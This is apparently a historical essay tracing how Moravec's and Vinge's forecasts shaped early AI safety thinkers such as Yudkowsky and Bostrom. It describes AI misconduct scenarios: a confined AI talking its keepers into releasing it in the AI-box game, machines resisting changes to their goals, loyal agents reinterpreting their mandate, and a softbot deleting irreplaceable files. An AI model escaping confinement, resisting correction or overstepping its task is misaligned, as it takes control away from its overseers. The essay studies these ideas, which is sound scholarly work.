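Drexler also suggested building rules into the machine, like Moravec's built-in laws. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous kind. He didn't say that building in such rules was impossible.

How much this matters depends on how much safety measures slow a company down. Profile, in *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, reported OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its most capable models takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the models themselves use. If the supply of chips doubles every seven months, it grows by 20 percent in less than two, so a company that monitors its models would be roughly two months behind one that doesn't. Most companies could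 probably accept that delay. But monitoring only involves watching what a machine does. Requiring a person to understand and approve each step before the machine acted would slow a company far more, and the delay would grow as the machine got faster.

Amodei thinks competition can also work in the opposite direction, which he calls a race to the top. He asks people who choose a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have the same effect, since few businesses want to hire an agent that might hack their suppliers. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced its delay, so investors didn't panic, though share prices move for many reasons.

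Buyers will reward safety they can see and benefit from. They have less reason to pay for protection against a small chance of a disaster that would hit everyone, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Zvi also objected that Anthropic can lead the "race to the top" only by staying near the front of the race to superintelligence, and that the "top" is still far from safe enough. Vinge's claim therefore seems too strong for ordinary safety features, but it may well be true of the strict rules he had in mind.

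### How bad could it be?

If people could neither prevent nor confine superhuman machines, Vinge thought the result could be "pretty bad". Humanity might become extinct, but he wasn't sure that this was the scariest possibility, and he considered how people treat animals. He thought a world of superhuman minds would still have plenty of uses for human-level minds, as components in devices or in larger minds. Some might only process signals. Others might be very like people, but so devoted to one task that a person like that would be put in a mental hospital today. These might be the closest remaining thing to human beings.

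Vinge found a little hope in what he remembered as Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", though he couldn't find where Good had written it. The rule is to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge called it wonderful and paradoxical, and said most of his friends didn't believe in it because it's so hard to say what anyone would gain by following it. Following the ordinary golden rule can benefit you, since the person you help today may help you tomorrow, but a superhuman mind has nothing to expect from us. It might follow Good's rule if it thought it was fairly likely to meet something still more powerful that would judge it by how it had treated weaker minds.

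### Initial conditions and intelligence amplification

Vinge thought people couldn't stop the singularity, but he pointed out that "we are the initiators" and could choose initial conditions that made some outcomes more likely than others. He compared this to starting an avalanche, since even the largest begins with something small, and admitted that it may not be clear what the right nudge is.

This is hard to reconcile with the inevitability argument. If competition is strong enough to ensure that someone builds superhuman machines, it should also push everyone towards the quickest method. People would abandon a safer method unless it was about as quick. Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA), which raises human ability through computers, networks and interfaces, might be such a method. He expected it to be much easier than building a separate artificial mind, because evolution had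 already solved the hardest problems in humans. He wanted people to see that work on networks and interfaces was as profound as AI research, though he didn't want less AI research.

He suggested projects that computer scientists could start at once:

- Let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, to find out how much a person can add to a strong program.
- Design decision aids in which the user guides the program as well as the other way round.
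- Use local networks to make groups that are more effective than their members, and treat the group as a combined organism.
- Develop interfaces that let people use computers and networks without sitting at a desk.
- Exploit the whole internet as a combination of people and machines. He thought this was progressing fastest and might bring about the singularity before anything else did.

He also looked at direct links between computers and nerves. A connection of only 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who otherwise had to choose from menus. Tapping the optic nerve might allow a million bits per second, but it would take a great many precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast connection without using up one of the brain's existing ones would be harder still, so he suggested experiments in which animal embryos developed with electrodes already in place.

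Some of this has happened. People carry phones connected to the internet, and brain implants let some paralysed people type or speak through a computer. The most revealing case is chess played by teams of humans and computers. Kasparov played an early match of this kind in 1998, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Since then chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing.

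One problem with IA as a route to safety is that a person helps a human-machine team only while they can do something the machine can't. After that, they slow it down. A machine that thinks a million times faster than its partner could do almost two years' worth of the partner's thinking in each minute it spent waiting. Teams that left the person out would then win, for the same reason that Vinge expected unrestricted machines to beat restricted ones. Connecting the person more closely to the machine might postpone this, but the person's neurons would still slow the team down.

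Vinge had different doubts about intelligence amplification (IA). He had hoped it would offer some clearly safer approaches, but he was sure only that people should consider it and that it might give them more options. One of his early readers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also thought that millions of years of evolution had left people treating competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one with a core "based on fang and talon". Including everybody wouldn't necessarily help, since some people would find it a nightmare if the internet woke up with all of humanity inside it.

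People also evolved to love their children and feel sorry for strangers, and a mind built from scratch would have no such feelings unless somebody knew how to supply them. We at least know roughly what a powerful human might want. That isn't very reassuring, because powerful humans have done a lot of harm, but it may be better than not knowing what a machine would want.

Vinge asked what people should wish for if they could arrange the singularity exactly as they liked. He wanted humans to "become their own successors", so that memory of their origins would temper any injustice. Those who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and perhaps even given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. Moravec planned a similar retirement for humans, but he wanted them to have real control for as long as it lasted, whereas Vinge would have settled for the appearance of control.

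Even then, he saw a difficulty. To live forever, a mind would have to keep growing, because otherwise after a few thousand years it would be more like a repeating tape loop than a person. He wondered what fellow-feeling it could have with the person it had originally been once it had grown great enough. If it had little, the people who had stayed behind could hardly rely on its memory of being human to protect them.

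## How did these forecasts reach the first AI safety thinkers?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Robin Hanson all took part in the Extropians' debates in the 1990s, so they knew what Moravec and Vinge had forecast. Around 2000 a few people began to treat the safety of superhuman machines as a problem to work on. Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000, and Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Hanson argued with both of them and was usually less worried.

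The first AI safety thinkers didn't necessarily get their ideas from these forecasts. Someone who wrote in 1998 that machines would soon design better machines could have taken the idea from Vinge, Good or a novel, or thought of it alone. The best evidence of influence is a person's own account of what changed their mind, preferably written soon afterwards. A citation is good evidence if the argument depends on the cited work. Letters and emails show that two people knew each other's views, though they may have gone on disagreeing. If two texts only resemble each other, both writers may have borrowed from somebody else.

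### Where people met the ideas

The Extropians published a magazine, *Extropy*, before they started their email list. In March 1993 it printed Moravec's "Pigs in Cyberspace", an essay about turning the matter of the universe into computation. NASA also printed the essay, but the future safety thinkers were more likely to read *Extropy*.

By 1997 the Extropians also had a list of recommended books, the *Extropian Principles reading list*. Its compiler wrote that the first ten titles alone would explain much of the Extropian worldview, but that listing a book didn't imply full agreement with it. The ten included *Mind Children*, Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, and *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990), in which the science writer Ed Regis described people, including Moravec, who planned to freeze the dead, colonise space or leave their bodies behind. A reader could therefore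 learn about uploading from Regis without opening *Mind Children*, and might never cite Moravec for it.

Greg Burch, a lawyer and a director of the Extropy Institute, reviewed *Robot* for the email list when it came out. *Moravec's "Robot"* (Burch, 1998) recommended the book as a history of AI and an account of the state of the art. Burch found "the same basic ideas" as in *Mind Children*, in more detail. He had misgivings about the last third, whose speculations he thought the novelist Greg Egan had made more entertaining. So if Moravec influenced the Extropians, he had mostly done so before 1998.

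The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology, was another meeting place. An undated page by the institute repeats Moravec's estimate for the retina, so his numbers circulated there at some point. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post by someone who says he was there, describes Yudkowsky giving his first public talk to five people at a Foresight conference in about 2001. The post relies on one person's memory after more than twenty years, so the details may be wrong.

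### Yudkowsky and page 47

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the Extropians on 7 September 1998 how he had come across Vinge. He had borrowed *True Names and Other Dangers*, a 1987 collection of Vinge's stories, from a library. On page 47 Vinge described the singularity as a point "where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". Yudkowsky thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew what he would do with his life. A few months after reading this, he published "Staring Into the Singularity", the essay with the ever-shorter doubling times that Hanson criticised.

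In another email that November, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he had read *Great Mambo Chicken* at 10 or 11, after three or four years of science fiction, and that it was his first real introduction to transforming the world with technology in the present. He was born in September 1979, so he must have read it almost as soon as it came out. In a December email, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds and mathematics, had changed his life at about 14, and that *True Names* had done so at 16.

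He said he was joking in the December email when he insisted that people must read the three books in that order and blamed another Extropian's lack of enthusiasm on having read them in the wrong one. But he had a reason for the order, which was that someone who opens *True Names* without knowing how fast technology can move will imagine "a slow AI seventy years away", as in the story. By his own account, then, Vinge convinced him partly because Regis and Hofstadter had prepared him.

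Yudkowsky's account is very good evidence that Vinge gave him his subject, because he wrote it down within about three years, cited the page, and did what he said he would do. It is much weaker evidence that Vinge also introduced him to the problem of safety. The sentence on page 47 was published six years before Vinge's 1993 essay, and Yudkowsky didn't mention the essay's arguments about confinement or extinction.

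Reading Vinge made him optimistic. He wrote that he had been sure "the Powers will be ethical" (Vinge's name for superhuman beings in *A Fire Upon the Deep*), and that he would therefore survive and become one himself. By September 1998 he still expected the Powers to be ethical, but he no longer thought this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms, since efficiency might require it. He still wanted the singularity, and said his dedication to it was "fairly unaffected" by whether the probability of such an outcome was 0 or 90 percent. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater.

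That is close to what Moravec had been saying for ten years. But Yudkowsky didn't mention Moravec, and he said he had been driven to the conclusion by refusing to let his wishes decide what he believed. He may have absorbed it as a child from Regis, or from the Extropians, or worked it out himself.

Yudkowsky's first fear of extinction had a different source, a debate about whether people could defend themselves against hostile nanotechnology. About ten years later, in *Raised in Technophilia*, he traced his early faith in technology to Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, which he read at nine. He thought this faith first weakened during the debate, in 1997 or 1998. Others proposed unbreakable walls made of diamond-like material. He replied that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon, and that people couldn't even secure computer networks, where they can observe and control every bit.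 By the end, he had noticed for the first time that the survival of all intelligent life from Earth was at risk.

He concluded that he should develop AI as fast as possible, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He had already planned to do this, and he later regarded the new reason as a way to avoid changing his mind. The first extinction risk he took seriously came from Drexler's nanotechnology, and for a while it made him more eager to build superhuman machines.

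There is little sign that he depended on Moravec. In the September 1998 debate reproduced by Finney and colleagues, his forecast that the singularity would follow superhuman AI within a year required very fast hardware, and he relied on Drexler's assurance that such hardware was possible. He mentioned computing power "equivalent to the human brain" but gave no figure or source. He also wrote that he could manage with much less, a substantial fraction of the 1998 internet, if he had ten years instead of five. If so, it didn't matter much to him whether Moravec had measured the brain correctly.

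### Bostrom's use of Moravec's number

These forecasts mattered to Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) argued that superhuman AI could plausibly arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skills. This definition excludes companies, and also the scientific community, which can't hold a conversation as a person can.

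Like Moravec, he wanted to know when computers would have as much power as a brain. He took Moravec's 100 trillion operations a second (10¹⁴) as a lower bound and added an upper bound of his own, which assumes that a computer has to simulate every neuron:

- The brain has about 100 billion neurons, with about 5,000 synapses each.
- Each synapse carries about 100 signals a second.
- Each signal contains about 5 bits.

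Their product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which Bostrom gave as 10¹⁷. The two bounds differ by a factor of a thousand because neurons duplicate much of each other's work, and an efficient program might replace a thousand of them at a time.

The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second. Bostrom worked out when a later one would reach each bound:

| Operations a second | Doubling every year | Doubling every 18 months |
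|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec's estimate) | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ (every neuron simulated) | 2015 | 2024 |

Moravec had used the same figure of 10¹⁴ to predict that home computers would match the brain's computing power before 2030. Bostrom's date is about twenty years earlier because he considered the most powerful computer in the world rather than one that costs $1,000. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to machines that powerful.

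Bostrom also defended the retina as a model for the rest of the brain. He expected evolution to have optimised a simple task like detecting edges more thoroughly than abstract thought, so the cortex would waste more of its activity than the retina does. If so, Moravec's estimate would be too high, if anything. Sandberg had argued nearly the opposite, and his own figure of 10¹⁶ lies between Bostrom's two bounds. Bostrom thanked Sandberg, Hanson, Finney and McCluskey for comments on the paper, so several of the Extropians who criticised Moravec and Vinge also helped with it.

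Bostrom seems to have misunderstood how Moravec got 10¹⁴. He wrote that Moravec had multiplied the computing power of an average neuron by the number of neurons in the brain. But Moravec got 10¹⁴ by comparing volumes. When he counted neurons, for *Mind Children*, he got 10¹³. If Bostrom had used the 10¹³ figure from the method he described, his earliest date would have been between 2000 and 2002, which might have made readers more suspicious of the method.

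Bostrom could have reached his main conclusion without Moravec's estimate, which supplied the early dates. He would still have had the upper bound, which put the hardware between 2015 and 2024. Even with ten more years for researchers to get access to it, that just about fits into the first third of the century.

Bostrom relied more heavily on Moravec to explain why AI had disappointed people in the 1970s and 1980s. He quoted a long passage in which Moravec said that researchers' computers had not become more powerful for decades. Bostrom concluded from this that the earlier failures were weak evidence of what AI would achieve with adequate hardware. He offered no other evidence about the computers researchers had used.

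His hardware forecast turned out well. In a 2005 postscript he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. His software forecasts were less accurate. He made what he called a wild guess that by 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for others to copy them. He also thought backpropagation, a method of training neural networks by correcting their errors, worked for a few thousand neurons but didn't scale well. Neural networks did start to succeed in about 2012, but they used backpropagation on a huge scale and didn't rely on the understanding of the brain he had expected. By 2008 he had made clear that he was only presenting the case for early superintelligence, and that he put the chance of it by 2033 below 50 percent.

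The evidence for Vinge's influence on this paper is weaker. Bostrom wrote that faster hardware would soon turn a human-level AI into what "has been called" weak superintelligence. This is Vinge's weak superhumanity under a slightly different name, but Bostrom didn't say who had called it that. He also argued that there is no natural point on the way to superintelligence at which opponents could persuade everyone to stop. Vinge had said something similar in 1993, though Bostrom put more emphasis on consumer demand for better medicine and smarter software.

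Bostrom and Vinge discussed each other's ideas in 1998. Bostrom commented on Vinge's essay and suggested that uploading might lead to a singularity. Hanson thought Vinge had rejected this route and left it out of the debate, but Vinge replied that he hadn't "written off Nick's upload scenario". Vinge liked uploading because it avoids most people's reasons for thinking that machine intelligence is impossible. Bostrom had published the first version of his paper by then, so its ideas can't have come from this exchange.

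### Hanson and uploads

Hanson had been in touch with both men for longer, and he nearly always disagreed with them. He argued with Moravec by email in July 1993 about who would own the robots, opened the commentary on Moravec's 1998 paper, and organised the debate about Vinge.

Hanson's best-known early work on the future is "If Uploads Come First", which *Extropy* published in 1994. Moravec had predicted in the same magazine that uploaded people would compete badly with AIs. Hanson used economics to work out what would happen if people learned to upload minds before they learned to build AIs. Suppose an uploaded engineer earns $50,000 a year and the computer that runs her costs $1,000 a year. Each extra copy then makes up to $49,000 in profit, so people will keep making copies until the wage falls close to $1,000. He later expanded this into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016).

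Hanson was not necessarily developing "Pigs in Cyberspace", though he clearly knew Moravec's work when he wrote, and both men described uploads struggling to pay for their own computing. McCluskey had told the Extropians in July 1993 that the first AIs would probably be uploaded humans, which is closer to Hanson's starting point than anything in Moravec's essay. It is impossible to say whether Hanson would have written the same thing without Moravec's work.

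### The standard textbook

Most AI researchers in the 1990s didn't read the Extropians' list and were much more likely to know *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which became the standard university textbook. Its first edition, in 1995, discussed Moravec's idea of gradually replacing a brain with electronics as a thought experiment about consciousness, in a chapter on philosophy. A student could read that discussion without learning that Moravec expected robots to take over.

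The second edition, in 2003, had a section on the ethics and risks of AI. Russell and Norvig quoted Good on the intelligence explosion and Vinge on the end of the human era, and reported that Moravec, in *Robot*, wasn't very alarmed by the idea of machines displacing people. They were sceptical about the singularity because other technologies had followed an S-shaped curve, in which growth looks exponential at first and then levels off. They thought it was quite a leap to assume that this one would be different.

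So within ten years of VISION-21, ordinary AI students were reading about both forecasts. The 2003 edition of Russell's textbook shows that he knew the arguments by then, but he became one of the best-known advocates of AI safety about a decade later. The arguments evidently didn't persuade him at once, and something else may have changed his mind.

### Good, Drexler and the novelists

Vinge's two essays do resemble current debates about AI, but many of the concepts they share with those debates were in print before he wrote. His admirers sometimes give him much more credit. Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* calls his extrapolations the basis of "basically all of our thinking on the topic to this day", and says the essays contain nearly every concept that AI engineers and effective altruists now argue about. The same post credits von Neumann with the idea that machines would quickly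 build better machines, but that argument is Good's, and the relevant passage of Ulam's memoir doesn't mention machines.

Yudkowsky's much later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* attributes the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good and builds its analysis on it. By then Yudkowsky evidently considered Good the right source for the argument, even though Vinge had set him on his course. He could have found Good through Vinge, who quoted Good at length in 1993. If so, Vinge mattered because he passed on an older argument, but the citation doesn't show how Yudkowsky found Good.

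Drexler's influence is harder to separate from Vinge's. Vinge's 1993 essay was partly a reply to *Engines of Creation*, which the Extropians also recommended to newcomers, so when Vinge and a later safety thinker share an idea, both may have got it from Drexler.

Asimov's influence was mostly negative. Moravec wanted to give robots an elaborate version of the Three Laws, but Yudkowsky thought the Laws belonged in stories. In *Re: Extropian Principles reading list*, part of the Extropians' discussion of their books, he wrote that trying to control AIs with the Three Laws was like trying to communicate with them using the Lens of Arisia, a telepathic device from E. E. Smith's space adventures.

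Yudkowsky took another story more seriously, recommending Egan's novel *Quarantine* (1992) as a "technical study" of why nobody can control humans or Powers by giving them arbitrary goals. In the novel, an organisation uses brain implants to make people completely loyal to it. Some of them reason that since only they are incapable of disloyalty, only they can decide what the organisation really is. They stay loyal to the organisation as they define it, and start working against the people who run it. Moravec's robot companies could reinterpret the laws in their scoring programs in the same way, but Yudkowsky was discussing Egan's book and may not have had Moravec's plan in mind.

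## What problem did the first AI safety thinkers take from them?

Vinge and Moravec led the first AI safety thinkers to expect that people would soon build machines far more capable than themselves. Yudkowsky and Bostrom concluded that somebody had to work out how to give the first such machine good goals. In 1996 Yudkowsky had still thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find the right goals by itself, so people only had to build it quickly.

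### From speed to goals

Yudkowsky was 17 when he published "Staring into the Singularity". He announced it in *Sites*, an email to the Extropians (Yudkowsky, 1996), saying that it would "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than people and explain why discussing life after the singularity was futile. The essay also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible.

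Two weeks later he had to defend himself against the charge of worshipping it. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, an email of 3 December 1996, he gave his reasons for saying that the Powers would be ethical:

- We pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch.
- It pays to question such goals. If there is a tissue within reach, there's no need to cross the room.
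- A mind that questions all its goals will look for one that justifies itself and depends on no other. Yudkowsky called this the Meaning of Life.
- If such a goal exists, it should be the same for every mind, so a Power would find it and act on it.

He therefore opposed building in anything like Asimov's laws, because he thought they might get in the way of the right goal and backfire "in a major, major way". If human lives turned out to have no objective meaning, he didn't care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms.

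The last step of the argument doesn't follow. A chess program that re-evaluates its subgoals will stop defending a pawn that no longer helps it win. But it judges each subgoal by whether it helps to win, so re-evaluating them never gives it a reason to give up winning. Even if there were one goal that every mind ought to have, a machine could learn about it and still not pursue it. Years later, a reader of the blog Overcoming Bias remarked that believing in a single meaning of life for all intelligent beings seemed natural only for very religious people, and that the young Yudkowsky hadn't been one.

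By 1998 Yudkowsky was less sure that there was a universal goal. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave a "moderate probability" that a superintelligence would become certain that all goals are worthless and then do nothing. He didn't worry about this, because if nothing matters then it makes no difference how anyone spent their effort. But he overlooked the possibility that a machine would find no universal goal and carry on with the one it already had. Everyone might die in that case, which would matter to people even if there were no universal goal.

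*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) was still mostly about speed. Yudkowsky wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and redesigns itself until it can "decide what to do next". He set a target date of 2010, and preferred 2005, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. Volunteers would write the core of the program, as they had written the Linux operating system, and an industry would grow up around it by making software cheaper to develop. A nonprofit Singularity Institute would pay for the rest. Yudkowsky expected the public to react badly, and wrote that supporters should be ready to fight or evade AI regulation, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China.

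The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, and within a year its main publication was about a new subject, Friendly AI. The institute released a draft called "Friendly AI" for comment in April 2001, apparently after eight months of work. In the finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that there is a question beyond how to create a mind, which is whether that mind will benefit the world. The institute's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, good for humans and humanity.

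In 2008 blog posts, Yudkowsky recalled that he first thought about Friendly AI as a contingency plan, in case there was no universal goal for a machine to discover. Having a plan for that case made it easier for him to admit that there probably was no such goal. He had taken the idea of a superhuman machine from Vinge and assumed the machine would be good, then noticed a flaw in his argument for this. So neither Vinge nor Moravec seems to have argued him out of his old view.

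#### What the book proposed

According to the Alignment Forum's summary of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky was concerned with how to design a goal system rather than which goals to put in it. He expected the programmers to make mistakes about the goals and wanted a machine that would help correct them.

An ordinary program can't do this. Suppose its programmers define its goal as making people smile, and it works out that it could paralyse everyone's face in a grin. By that definition this would be a success, and the programmers' horror would be irrelevant. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to treat what its programmers told it as evidence about a goal it might have misunderstood. It would then take their horror as a sign that smiling wasn't quite what they had meant. Stuart Russell later proposed a similar machine, which is uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour.

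This improves on Moravec's robot companies, which would have found loopholes in their built-in laws until people closed them. But it works only if the machine already cares what its programmers meant, and someone has to build at least that much in correctly. The Alignment Forum also describes a safeguard that Yudkowsky called a "controlled ascent", in which the programmers ask an AI that is about to improve itself very rapidly to wait while they catch up. Like Good's docile machine, the AI would have to be cooperative enough to agree.

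The institute eventually reversed its original purpose. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later statement of its aims by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, credited the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good and the name "singularity" to later authors such as Vinge. It said that the institute wanted to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion.

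### Bostrom's two papers

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) listed the same worry among many others. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Trial and error doesn't work for such risks, because nobody gets a second trial. He complained that scholars had published more about the dung fly than about existential risks, and thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent.

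He ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the possible causes of sudden extinction, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

His references show fairly clearly what he took from whom. He cites Moravec's two books and 1998 paper, Vinge's essay, and work by himself and others when he mentions the creation of the first superintelligence. He refers the reader to Yudkowsky's draft on Friendly AI for what might go wrong with its goals. He thought a war between people and robots of roughly human ability, a scenario popular in the press, was extremely unlikely.

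*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) concentrated on the machine. It describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and resists any attempt to change its goal. The table compares Bostrom's views by then with the forecasts he cited.

| Question | Moravec | Vinge | Bostrom in 2003 |
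|---|---|---|---|
| When will superhuman machines arrive? | Human level by 2040, then beyond | 2005 to 2030 | Perhaps within the lifetime of people now alive |
| How fast will the change be? | Decades | Perhaps very sudden | Perhaps days from human level to superhuman |
| Who will end up in control? | The winners of a long competition | Nobody can know | Quite possibly one machine without rivals |
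| What will it value? | Roughly what we value, at least at first | Our ideas of good and evil may not apply | Whatever its designers gave it |

### What they kept

Bostrom was less confident about dates than either forecaster. His argument required only that the probability of superhuman machines be too large to ignore, so it was hard to refute by pointing to missed deadlines.

Bostrom agreed with Vinge that a general superintelligence wouldn't be a mere tool. It could make its own plans and take the initiative, so he thought it more appropriate to regard it as an autonomous agent. He also doubted that people could keep it confined, even on an isolated computer that could exchange only text with its keepers. As evidence he cited a game from 2002 in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and a volunteer played its keeper, talking by text. Two volunteers who had been sure that they wouldn't release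 the AI did so. Bostrom called this preliminary evidence, but even that is too strong, because there were only two volunteers and nobody else has seen what Yudkowsky said to them.

In 1996 Yudkowsky argued that change would be sudden because computers would speed up their own development. Hanson answered, in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, that "computer power does not equal smartness". *Singularity Analysis* has a better version of the argument, which separates the machine's hardware from the efficiency of its software. A more intelligent machine can write more efficient software, which makes it more intelligent still. This process takes off if the gains don't shrink, and otherwise gets stuck.

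Max More asked why a machine that reached human level should shoot past it. Yudkowsky replied that a machine with every human ability would already be superhuman, because it would also have the abilities of a computer. He imagined Kasparov with Deep Blue inside his head. Kasparov wonders how to get his queen to a certain square, blanks out for a fraction of a second, and has examined a million moves. Yudkowsky expected the machine to get stuck well below human level, when it could improve its code but didn't yet understand its own design. After that it would pass people quickly. He said several times that More could be right, and called his own view a guess. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the final stage might take days, and cited Vinge and the 1998 debate for the idea.

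If the change takes days, nobody can repair the machine's goals afterwards, so the first design matters most. Vinge had said that people could choose the initial conditions but that he didn't know which ones to choose. Bostrom thought the top goal was the initial condition to worry about, because a machine would try to keep it. Parents who love their children won't take a pill that would make them stop caring about them, however pleasant life would be afterwards. Similarly, a machine whose top goal is to help people wouldn't change that goal, because it would predict that people would get less help as a result.

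Bostrom limited this argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal. He admitted that people may not have one, and recommended building machines that do. The argument also covers only deliberate changes. Moravec had expected his machines' principles to change by accident and through competition, and a machine that tries to stay the same can still be outcompeted by a different one.

### What they rejected

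#### Nobody can know what will happen

In 1996 Yudkowsky held a more extreme view than Vinge of how unpredictable superhuman minds would be. But if nobody can say anything about what such a mind will do, there's no point in designing it carefully. Friendly AI requires that people can foresee how the design will affect some features of the outcome.

Chess shows how this is possible. Most people can predict that they will lose to a grandmaster, even though they can't predict any of the grandmaster's moves. If you know what a player wants and how good the player is, you can predict something about how the game will end but very little about the moves that lead there. Similarly, someone who knew that a superintelligence wanted paperclips could predict that it would make a great many of them without knowing how.

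AI safety researchers took up a narrower form of Vinge's problem. If a machine designs a more intelligent successor, it can't check the successor's plans one by one, for the same reason that we couldn't check the machine's. It needs grounds for trusting a mind whose actions it can't predict. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's institute, named this problem "Vingean reflection".

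#### Competition will settle it

Moravec thought competition would decide which machines inherited the future, and he accepted that result. Bostrom agreed with most of this forecast but classed the outcome as an existential disaster. In an appendix to *Existential Risks*, he described a future in which uploaded people and machines copy themselves almost instantly, so that evolution speeds up enormously. Some of them, whom he called "hobbyists", spend part of their resources on things they enjoy. The rest spend everything on growth, and the hobbyists' share of resources shrinks until they own almost nothing or die out. The winners might do nothing that we value, and they might not even be conscious.

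Bostrom proposed changing what competition rewards, for example by taxing those without hobbies. If a hobbyist spends a tenth of its income on music and everyone else reinvests everything, a 10 percent tax on everyone else leaves both with the same share of income to reinvest. But a society that doesn't levy the tax will outgrow one that does. In Moravec's forecast, robot companies would escape their taxes by moving into space. So Bostrom thought that solving the problem required a "singleton", a single independent authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

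This would stop the competition, but it would also make any mistake in the singleton's values permanent. Under Moravec's plan, a machine with terrible goals would at least have rivals. Bostrom noticed part of the problem, warning that a few people who controlled the first superintelligence might make it serve only themselves.

### Could a brilliant machine have a stupid goal?

The paperclip machine illustrates the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently. In 2012 Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis, stating that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like two axes on a graph, where moving along one doesn't move you along the other.

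A program that plans car journeys shows why this is plausible. It needs a map, a way of searching for routes and a destination. A better map and a faster search will get you there more quickly, whether you're going to a hospital or to rob a bank, but they won't change the destination. Hume made a similar point in the eighteenth century when he wrote that reason alone can't tell us what to want.

Moravec had relied on this when he designed his robot companies, whose planners were meant to serve whatever the scoring programs rewarded. But he didn't apply it to his mind children, which he more or less assumed would be decent.

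His main reason for confidence was that robots would learn from people and imitate their goals. He could still be right about this, but because intelligence and goals are independent, greater intelligence won't correct a robot's goals if the imitation fails. A robot could also know what people value without valuing it, just as a successful con man knows what his victims care about without caring about it himself. The effect of an upbringing also depends on the learner's initial nature. A baby may come to share its parents' politics, but a puppy raised in the same house with the same affection won't.

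The paperclip machine is also a problem for Moravec's other reason, that the growth of intelligence is good wherever it happens. Moravec had promised more interesting stories than the human ones, but a machine that covers the galaxy with factories doesn't provide one, even though it may be the most intelligent thing that has ever existed. Anyone who finds this a waste must care about what the intelligence is used for.

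Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think anyone who fully understood morality would be moved by it. That was roughly Yudkowsky's position in 1996. They may be right about people, but relying on this claim for machines would be reckless, since nobody can test it on a superintelligence beforehand.

I find a different objection stronger. The thesis is only that a brilliant paperclip machine is possible, not that anyone is likely to build one, and engineers don't pick goals at random. To conclude that there is a serious danger, one must also believe that good goals are hard to specify or instil. Bostrom's calculator and Yudkowsky's work on programmers' errors are arguments for this extra claim, which a critic can reject while accepting the thesis.

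### A different starting point

Other researchers had come to AI safety through work on ordinary software. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, were building "softbots", programs that carry out errands on computer networks. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), named after Asimov's rule against harming people, they asked how a softbot could avoid doing damage.

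In their example, a user asks a softbot to bring disk use below 90 percent. The softbot succeeds, but the user then finds that it deleted irreplaceable files that had no backup. It did what the user asked, and nobody had told it that these files mattered.

Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of instruction to go with the goal:

- "Don't disturb" forbids the agent to make certain statements false. If the statement is that every file without a backup still exists, the agent can't delete such a file at any step of its plan. It need not repair damage that was there when it started.
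- "Restore" asks the agent to put things back afterwards. It may compress a file to make room for a job, but should expand it again at the end.

They worked out how a planning program could check each step against these instructions while it was looking for a plan. The scheme works only if the agent knows what its actions will do and somebody lists the things it shouldn't disturb. But other researchers could run the program, find a case where it failed and improve it.

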